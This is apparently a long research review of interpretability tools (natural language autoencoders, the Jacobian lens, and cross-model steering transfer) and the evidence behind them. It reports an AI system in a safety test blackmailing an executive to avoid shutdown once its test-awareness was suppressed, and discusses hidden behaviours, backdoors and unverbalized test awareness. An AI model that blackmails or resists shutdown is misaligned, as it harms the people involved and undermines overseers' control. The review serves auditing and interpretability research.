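### Three comparisons with simpler methods

Hu and Greenblatt also compared the NLAs' reconstructions with a constant guess, the average activation across the problems. For Qwen, the constant guess was closer to the real activations than the NLA's reconstructions were. When they varied only the price of a can of soup in one problem, the constant guess was closer than the reconstructions from all three NLAs. Gemma's NLA did respond to the changing price, but its errors were larger than the differences the price made to the activations.

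This is compatible with a high training score. Suppose activations from all kinds of text have a variance of 1 and the NLA's squared error is 0.25, so it explains 75% of the variance. If activations from similar mathematics problems have a variance of only 0.2, the same error gives a score of 1 − 0.25/0.2 = −0.25, which is worse than guessing their average. An NLA can therefore be good at distinguishing mathematics from poetry but poor at distinguishing between mathematics problems.

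The researchers next tested whether the texts might be educated guesses. A verbalizer that can recover roughly what the problem was could make up a plausible solution, whatever the model did. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem statements and some sample texts, and asked it to invent new texts without seeing any activations. A single invented text usually led to a worse reconstruction than the NLA's own text, but the best of ten led to one that was as good. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that a text describes the model's real reasoning.

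The third comparison concerned one of the two convincing explanations of a mistake. Gemma had to find the smallest number $n$ for which $2^n - 1$ and $2^n + 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's text referred to Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of these. Claude Opus easily guessed the same mistake without the text. Editing the mistake out of the text and steering with the difference made Gemma answer correctly, but steering with a direction from an unrelated problem also corrected its answers 17% of the time.

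Hu and Greenblatt conclude that the open NLAs possibly reveal internal reasoning, "but definitely not reliably". They caution that models of this size may not do much hidden reasoning, and that a model may not have settled on an answer by the layer the NLA reads.

### Other tests of open NLAs

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the Qwen NLA can separate true statements from false ones. The reconstructor converted competing texts into activations, and the text whose activation was closest to the real one won. The correct text won all 320 comparisons against texts describing other conversations, but the original won only 60.2% of the time against a copy with one altered claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark".

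With 35 examples, 60.2% is not clearly better than chance. The test also assumes that the NLA's original text was true, although NLA text often contains made-up details. If the original claim was also false, there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it. The result therefore shows that changing one claim barely affects the reconstruction, but it is a less certain measure of how well the reconstructor detects falsehoods.

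*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the related argument that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does in the model, and that training rewards only the identification.

Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom co-wrote the NLA paper with Fraser-Taliente, tested whether the Gemma 27B NLA helps Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether an edit to a prompt will change Gemma's behaviour. In one example, Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Access to the NLA did not improve Claude's predictions, and neither did access to sparse autoencoders. The NLA's texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never stated that one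 caused the other.

NLAs have done better on models fine-tuned to keep a secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a particular word. It gave the NLA the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models. This agrees with the result of the auditing game. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that the secret stands out in such models because nothing in the prompt explains it. When a model misbehaves without special training, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, which is harder to pick out.

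*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. It found that how easily an agent could expose a model's hidden behaviour depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Anthropic's auditing game used a single model, so its 12–15% success rate may not be typical. Outsiders could test NLAs on the public *AuditBench* models to find out how much the success rate varies.

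Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA can bring out information its model can't report. They trained NLAs for Qwen3 8B and asked the model to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen usually guessed better from the NLA's texts than from the document. Mossing also co-wrote the original paper, so this isn't an independent test, but the code is public.

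They also found that longer training made the NLAs worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used on mathematics problems, even though their reconstructions kept improving. Giving the verbalizer activations from several layers and from earlier tokens improved some results. Rewarding true claims in a short final training stage made the texts more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

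### Do these weaknesses apply to Claude's NLAs?

Both the Claude NLAs and the open ones produce invented details, since Anthropic found them in the output of its own NLA for Opus 4.6. The two groups also have similar reconstruction scores and the same training objective, which rewards a text for identifying an activation whether or not each claim in it is true. So there is no reason to assume that the Claude NLAs can separate a true claim from a similar false one much better than the Qwen NLA does.

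The mathematics results are harder to apply to Claude. Opus 4.6 is much more capable than the open models and may do more reasoning internally, which would leave more for its NLA to describe. The verbalizer is also a copy of Opus, so it may be better at describing what it receives. On four of five tests in Anthropic's study, the Opus NLA did better than those for two smaller Claude models, despite its lower reconstruction scores. But a larger model doesn't always give better results, since Llama's NLA did only about as well on the mathematics problems as the one for the smaller Gemma 27B.

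A poor result on mathematics is only weak evidence against the findings on test awareness. To follow a calculation, an NLA has to get specific numbers right, and it often gets such details wrong. NLAs are most reliable on broad themes that recur across many tokens, as a suspicion of being tested can.

A more serious concern is that the texts may be educated guesses. If an activation represents a programming problem from SWE-bench, the verbalizer might recognise the problem and mention the benchmark, even if Opus had not made that connection while working on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbalizer sees only one activation at a time, but they call this speculation. Their steering results show that the NLA responds when they strengthen or weaken a representation of being tested, but not how many of the unsteered responses flagged on SWE-bench contained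 one, so the 26% could be too high. It could also be too low, as the result on the blackmail test was.

The findings with independent support depend much less on how reliable NLAs are. Anthropic found the faulty training examples behind the Russian replies, and those examples would explain the behaviour even if every NLA text about it was right only by chance. Outsiders can't inspect the examples, but doubting the open NLAs is no particular reason to reject that explanation.

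Only Anthropic can measure how often the Claude NLAs make the errors found in the open ones. Hu and Greenblatt would like to see their mathematics test run on NLAs for the most capable models. Anthropic could do this and publish the scores without releasing Claude's weights or activations.

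## The Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns activations into words with less compute than the natural language autoencoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had already tried to replicate the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He and two scholars in the MATS research programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, worked from an advance draft. Their results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited reviews that Anthropic published with the paper.

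### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies this step to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens assumes every layer represents concepts along the same directions as the final layer. This is roughly true of late layers, but in earlier layers the lens often produces meaningless words.

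The J-lens corrects for the difference between layers. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activation at token $t$ would shift the final residual stream at that token and at each later token $t'$. This gives a matrix of slopes, known as a Jacobian, for each pair of tokens. They average the matrices over many tokens and prompts, and then read activations through the average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\bigr)$$

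If $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

For a toy example, suppose that activations have two numbers, and that the final layer treats the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "legs". The logit lens would read an earlier activation of (1, 3) as mostly "legs". But suppose that a small increase in the second number raises the final "spider" score by 1.5 times as much on one prompt and 0.5 times as much on another. On both prompts, an increase in the first number raises the "legs" score by the same amount. The average map is then

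$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), so the J-lens reads "spider".

The slopes from a single prompt partly reflect how the model is using a concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 prompts to isolate a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. Including later words matters a good deal, since versions of the J-lens that consider only the current token do only slightly better than the logit lens, according to Nanda.

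The Jacobian lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in each layer, called a J-lens vector. These vectors come with labels, unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, but a concept that takes two or more tokens to write has no J-lens vector.

J-lens vectors also let researchers swap one concept for another. If the columns of $V$ are the vectors for two words, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

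where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the strengths of the two words and $\sigma$ exchanges them. An activation with strength 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would end up with 1 for "spider" and 4 for "ant". The rest of the activation stays the same.

### The part of the activation that Claude reasons with

Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude relies on a small set of representations when it reports what it is thinking about or reasons in several steps. They call this set the J-space and define it as the activations that can be formed by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in any layer. Its contents become meaningful about a third of the way through the model, and the next token replaces them in the last few layers. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness,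 but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer names the animal, so Claude has to identify it as a hidden step. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token, Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

The researchers repeated this on 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, each time swapping in a random alternative concept from the same category. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top choice in 70% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

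The swap could change the answer directly if the "spider" vector contains a little of "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if Claude first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space part of a concept's representation accounts for most of its effect on the model's answers. For 90 prompts, they built a direction for the hidden concept from average activations, without the J-lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained roughly 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the J-space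 part fixed.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for tasks that don't depend on the J-space. They gave Claude a Spanish passage that never named its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could detect an inserted French sentence.

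Results were similar across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, but the swap affected only some of them. So a researcher who only read the lens would not have known when Claude was using that information.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words Claude was about to write. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero, but Claude classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

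Outsiders can explore examples of Claude's J-lens readouts in the paper's viewer, but they can fit a lens or repeat a swap only on open models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a code repository and a Neuronpedia demonstration for open-weight models, which makes this a paired release.

### What Nanda's team found in Qwen

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia fitted their lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, while Anthropic used 1,000 prompts. They left out the first four tokens, whose activations were unusually large, and measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last. The smaller sample probably made little difference. In Anthropic's tests, as Nanda reads them, 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and a single prompt gave a respectable lens.

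The team had to write new test questions suited to what Qwen could do. They judged how well the J-lens could read a concept by how highly it ranked the expected word, and judged swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. They compared the J-lens with the logit lens, and compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping its Chinese equivalent or the answer.

| Test | Outcome in Qwen 3.6 27B |
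|---|---|
| Multilingual questions | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Verbal report: swapping the item that the model has thought of | Weak but positive effect |
| Directed modulation: thinking of one thing while writing another | Moderate success |
| Layer structure: groups of layers with similar J-lens vectors | Similar but less clean, with four or five bands instead of three |
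| Multi-step recall | Swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhyming couplets | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The verdict on word association involves some judgement. The test was very hard because it accepted only one correct word per question, and when the team looked at examples, they found that relevant words ranked well above others.

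The team also tried the method on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters. Fitting a lens on four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end processors, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly. The trial shows that fitting a J-lens is feasible for very large models, but it is much weaker evidence that the findings from Claude hold at that size.

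### How to read the failures

Nanda thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic could plausibly come from experimenter error or from Qwen being a weaker model. Mistakes are easy to make with this method. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts that each gave plausible numbers. Only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors.

The paper's formula also differs slightly from what Anthropic ran. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that the released code sums the effects on later tokens instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 tokens of each prompt. But a serious flaw in Nanda's lens would probably have spoiled the multilingual and typo tests too. If there was a mistake, it is more likely in the questions or scoring for the two tests that failed.

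In Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed the planned rhyme "fight" at the start of a couplet's second line, and swapping it for "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light". Separate, earlier rhyme experiments found little planning of this kind in Qwen3 models, so there may be a real difference between the models, with Qwen 3.6 27B planning less than Claude when writing poetry.

The arithmetic test may have run into a limit of the lens. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into single digits. In such a model 21 is not a token, so the J-lens has no vector for it, even if the model calculates in the same order as Claude.

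The swaps in the multi-step recall test affected the model's answers, but possibly not by changing an intermediate step. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might first identify France and then look up its capital. Or it might combine champagne's general association with French things and the cue "capital city" to produce "Paris" directly. In the second case there is no intermediate step, but swapping "France" for another country would still shift the answer, because the vectors for France and Paris overlap.

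The second explanation predicts that swapping "Paris" should work at least as well as swapping "France", and the team saw this in Qwen. In Claude, swapping the intermediate worked earlier, which favours the first explanation. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and included too many related pairs like France and Paris. Pairs with less in common, such as "spider" and "8", would make a better test. Anyone can run that test, since the model and Anthropic's code are public.

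### Chinese tokens for "what does this mean?"

The replication also found an effect of Qwen's vocabulary that was not in the paper. The vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, some of which each express what takes several words in English. The J-lens can therefore pick up some concepts in Qwen that it would miss in a model with mostly English tokens.

Nanda's team found four such Chinese tokens, with meanings like "what does this mean" and "this sentence", that appeared when a text was ambiguous. One example was "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. It looks like ordinary prose until the line break suggests a song or poem. The lens showed the Chinese tokens at the line break and "song" or "poem" soon after. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much less prominent and the genre appeared earlier.

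The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, but much less often on Wikipedia articles. To test whether they affect Qwen's behaviour, the researchers steered against them. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but with the steering it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Across six prompts with 50 replies each, Qwen recognised puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often with the steering.

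Nanda presents this finding as preliminary. The researchers chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent and used the strongest steering that still left the replies coherent, so they may have damaged Qwen's understanding more generally. Steering at a single token did not work, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect. If the finding holds up, the lens can show both the concepts a model is working with and the kind of processing it is about to do.

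### Four claims and what Qwen can say about them

Nanda divides the paper's argument into four claims and judges them separately.

| Claim | Nanda's view | What tests on Qwen can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific: models keep some intermediate results in a shared internal space | Convinced | Evidence that such a space exists in a second model |
| Methodological: the logit lens and the J-lens both give access to it, and the J-lens is better | Convinced | A direct comparison of the two lenses |
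| Practical: the J-lens is useful, for example in alignment audits | Somewhat convinced | Cases where it suggests a good hypothesis about Qwen |
| Philosophical: the space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion | Evidence on single properties, but not on whether the analogy is apt |

Nanda says that the team replicated the core claims, but the individual results support the scientific claim less strongly than that suggests. Nanda found the swaps in multi-step recall, poetry and arithmetic among the most persuasive evidence in the Claude study, but none of these three tests clearly succeeded in Qwen. The multilingual test did succeed, but Nanda considers its results only mildly interesting and worries that they could be spurious, because words with the same meaning in two languages may have similar vectors anyway. Nanda's confidence in the scientific claim is therefore based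 mostly on experiments that only Anthropic can rerun, and on a prior belief that such a space was likely to exist.

Better swaps could strengthen the evidence from open models. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, studied small models whose parts communicate through a shared channel. One part may send a fact that another combines with its own knowledge, or it may send the finished answer for the other to pass on. Cutting the channel and swapping its contents in the usual way gave the same results for two models that differed in this respect.

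He and Wu solve this by choosing swaps for which each explanation predicts a different answer. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. They ask where the football is, and insert a message from another story in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The model will answer "room" if it ignores the message, "kitchen" if it passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it combines the message with Bill's location in the original story.

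Gurnee and colleagues partly address this problem. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". A vector that carried only one of these answers could not have produced all three, although one that carried a little of each might have. Across 16 such question types about countries, animals, months and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

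### How independent was the review?

Anthropic chose its reviewers. Nanda, who posted the commentary as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, states there that Anthropic asked for it. Inviting reviewers can bias a set of reviews even when every reviewer is candid, because a company can choose people who are likely to find the work interesting. Nanda was a sympathetic choice in that respect, having already suspected that models have a space of this kind.

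The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose comments are in the same collection, describe several rounds of discussion during which Anthropic added experiments, partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the paper, but it makes the commentary closer to peer review than to an outside audit.

Still, Nanda works for a competitor, and the experiments used a model that Anthropic doesn't control. The commentary reports the failures and disputes some of Anthropic's interpretations. The invitation is therefore little reason to trust the Qwen results less, particularly since others can rerun them. It matters more for Nanda's overall endorsement of the findings on Claude, because that endorsement relies on data that Anthropic collected and selected.

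### Later tests of the J-lens against the logit lens

Since July, other researchers have fitted J-lenses to many open models. The Hugging Face collection *Jacobian lens* contains lenses that its creators fitted with Anthropic's code. *JLence*, an independent implementation, runs on a laptop and supports four Qwen and Gemma models.

*J-Space* (2026), an article published a week after the paper, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24, then showed "legs" and "claws". This is consistent with the claim that the J-lens can find a hidden step earlier, but it is only one prompt, and *J-Space* did not test the result with a swap on Gemma.

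*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's next token, which is a poor test of a tool meant to show concepts other than the next token. Even in Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens rarely shows the next token until the last few layers. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting later tokens, where it should have had an advantage.

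The author, a self-described beginner, fitted the lenses on at most 150 texts and notes that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a good reason not to assume the J-lens is better in every model. It has little bearing on Claude or on hidden reasoning steps, which the test did not examine.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared how well the lenses identify backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors and compared its weights before and after. They used each lens to turn the difference into a ranked list of words and looked for a word that named the hidden behaviour. In 10 of 12 settings, the J-lens gave that word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. But it rarely improved the ranking for all layers combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

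A refined version, the J++-lens, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobians separately for groups of similar activations, then gives more weight to the groups that produce sensible words. In 11 settings, it ranked a word for the backdoor in its top ten. But when the researchers compared activations instead of weights, results were mixed for both versions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the lens tends to favour directions whose effects grow and stay consistent as they pass through the model. The paper takes no position on whether this amounts to a workspace.

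### Can the lens reveal what a model is hiding?

In one of Anthropic's practical examples, a safety test gave Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for these and similar words, the share of replies in which Claude openly described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 replies.

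Nanda finds the words the lens shows fairly persuasive but is more cautious about the blackmail result. Removing the vectors may only have stopped Claude from writing that the situation was a test, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and to miss some important things and raise many false alarms, but still wants to build one for Gemini, Google's closed model.

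*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens just before a model's reply to predict whether the reply would contain a particular marker. Anthropic's scoring method gave a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely better than chance. A score that used a longer list of words reached 0.717, although it was still close to chance on one benchmark. An auditor who relied on Anthropic's shorter list would have concluded that the lens contained almost no useful information.

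A reader of Nanda's post tested the published lens for Qwen2.5 7B on a model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, while a simple method that counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better.

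## How far findings carry from one model to another

Attempts to repeat closed-model findings on open models have had mixed results. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o and in many open models. Researchers found rhyme planning at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B, but not in most of the other open models they tested. How far a finding carries depends partly on what we expect to find in the second model.

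| What might carry over | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A method | The Jacobian lens | The method gives checkable results on the second model |
| A phenomenon | Training on bad advice in one subject causes bad behaviour in others | The second model does the same |
| A particular direction or circuit | GPT-4o's toxic persona direction | The same direction, translated into the second model's coordinates, has the same effect |
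| A measured rate | Signs of test awareness in 16% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses on one test | The second model gives a similar number |

Methods, directions, circuits and rates can each carry over from one model to another without the others. Nanda's team got the Jacobian lens to work on Qwen 3.6 27B, but several of the findings from Claude did not reappear there. Methods carry over most easily because researchers only have to run them again, though a method's advantage over alternatives may not carry over with it. Transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders on GPT-2 but worse on Gemma 2. Most of the dispute is about directions, circuits and rates.

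### When two models have the same circuit

Each model has its own weights, so two models never share a circuit in the literal sense. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott proposes five ways in which circuits can correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Positional: they sit at a similar depth.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training.
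- Relational: they connect to other parts of the model in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Induction heads are Trott's best example. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They meet the first four criteria because they exist in models of many sizes, form at similar times in training, sit at similar relative depths and work with a head that attends to the previous token.

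Trott tested two of the criteria on heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads formed at about the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied more. In the 14M model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although the design and the training data were identical.

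A paper that names a specific head in a specific layer therefore describes one training run, and even a second run of the same model may differ. Trott studied some of the simplest heads and measured only where they attend, not what they contribute, so more complicated circuits could vary more.

Outsiders can't apply any of the five criteria to a closed model, because even the functional one requires finding the component. The criteria also don't cover how often a model uses a mechanism, and two models with the same mechanism can use it at very different rates.

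### Carrying a steering direction to a larger model

Before researchers can steer a second model with a direction, they have to translate it into that model's coordinates. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used the vocabulary as a dictionary. Models in the same family have the same tokens, and each model has a vector for every token in the matrix that produces its final scores. The researchers took 100,000 tokens and fitted a linear map $A$ that turns the source model's token vectors into the target's. They then steered the target with the source's direction $v$ at strength $\alpha$:

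$$h' = h + \alpha A v$$

Lee and colleagues steered the 8B version of Llama 3 using directions from the 1B and 3B versions for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. These usually shifted its answers to multiple-choice questions in much the same way as its own directions did. Directions for toxic language also worked across the four sizes of GPT-2. The method relies on both models arranging their vocabularies similarly, and the three sizes of Gemma 2 were much less alike in this respect than those of GPT-2 or Llama 3. Lee and colleagues tested steering only on GPT-2 and Llama 3.

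Oozeer and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small network to translate activations between models. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which Oozeer co-wrote, summarises the results. Steering with a direction found in a 0.5B Qwen model suppressed a backdoor in that model, and the translated direction did the same in a 1.5B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model. Steering reduced the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 5%.

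Upadhyay and colleagues cite both studies to argue that frontier developers should have to release small open counterparts of their models. They write that a small model's direction can control "much larger systems", but 3 billion parameters is still small. They also don't mention the exception that Lee and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

### A linear map across 110 pairs of models

A much broader test followed in November 2026. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 110 ordered pairs. They tried to transfer three tools from one model to another: a refusal direction, a direction that scores whether a candidate answer is correct, and a probe that separates positive film reviews from negative ones.

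1. They ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and recorded the activation at the last token. After subtracting the averages, this gives a matrix $X$ for the source and $Y$ for the target, with one row per prompt.
2. They fitted a linear map $W$ by ridge regression, which minimises $\lVert Y - XW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$. The second term keeps the numbers in $W$ small.
3. They built the tool in the source. For refusal, this was the average activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the average on 128 harmless ones, written $\delta_S$.
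4. They used $\delta_S W$, rescaled, in the target.

To score the result, they compared the carried tool's effect with that of the target's own tool:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Suppose the target model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 82% when steered with its own refusal direction, and 42% when steered with the direction carried over from another model. The carried direction raises refusals by 40 percentage points and the model's own direction raises them by 80, so recovery is 40/80, or 50%.

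The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. The first three columns of results show recovery, and the last shows the probe's accuracy. The targets' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, science questions | Correctness, common misconceptions | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
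| The same, plus unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: a random source direction, with the ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

Negative recovery means that the tool chose answers less accurately than the model does without it.

A control using random directions matters because large changes to an activation can alter behaviour whatever their direction. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed that transferred a misalignment direction across four model families and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much as the misalignment direction did. In Armstrong and colleagues' own experiments, random directions had almost no effect on refusal.

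With the extra prompts, refusal directions carried over equally well within and between model families. The direction from Llama 3.2 1B even steered Llama 3.1 70B with 101% recovery. Size mattered for science questions, where the two smallest source models did worse than the rest. The averages leave out target models whose own tool doesn't work. For refusal, this excludes models such as Mistral 7B, which rarely refuses even harmful requests. The averages therefore show how well a tool transfers to a model already known to have a working equivalent.

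### Why the training prompts matter

A regression can learn only about directions along which its training data vary. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score, which is the share of a tool's length that survives the map's fitting:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta_S S\rVert}{\lVert \delta_S\rVert}, \qquad S = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X$$

If the training activations have a total squared spread of $s$ along some direction, $S$ multiplies the tool's component along that direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$. For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the tool is (0.6, 0.8), and the training prompts have a spread of 99 along the first coordinate and none along the second. The first component shrinks to 0.594, the second becomes zero, and coverage is 0.59. Adding prompts with a spread of 9 along the second coordinate restores that component to 0.72 and raises coverage to 0.93.

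In the experiments, refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%, which helps to explain earlier failures. A map fitted to one subject explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that subject, but on other subjects its predictions were much worse than guessing the average. A single map fitted to all nine subjects did almost as well as the maps fitted to one subject each.

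Coverage indicates whether the prompts are suitable, but not whether two models correspond. Among model pairs that used the ordinary-question map, coverage had almost no correlation with the recovery of refusal.

Some of the success with the extra prompts follows almost automatically from the method. When the training prompts include harmful and harmless instructions, the regression learns where each group lies in both models. It then maps the difference between the groups in the source to the difference between them in the target, and the researchers define the target's own refusal direction as that difference. A direction built in the target from just 16 prompts of each kind, without any source model, recovered 97% of the effect. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence that the models' refusal directions correspond, because that map had no examples of the difference to learn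 from.

The other two tools are stronger evidence for transfer, because the researchers could not find good equivalents in the target model without labels. But they used these tools only to read activations, not to steer. They also didn't try to transfer sparse autoencoder features or circuits, which are what most of the closed-model studies report.

### Unsafe tool calls in larger models of the same family

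Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied whether chat models with access to software tools propose harmful actions, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. In a smaller model, they found a direction associated with unsafe proposals. They then used a linear map, fitted on harmless tool-use prompts, to carry the direction to a larger model of the same family. The table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the rate of unsafe proposals when the instructions told the model to refuse unethical requests.

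| Larger model | Direction carried from the smaller model | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (from 9B) | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B (from 8B) | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (from 8B) | 27.5 | 76.8 |

Nobody could have predicted the size of these effects from the smaller models. The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each direction, but even the order of the effects changes from one model family to the next.

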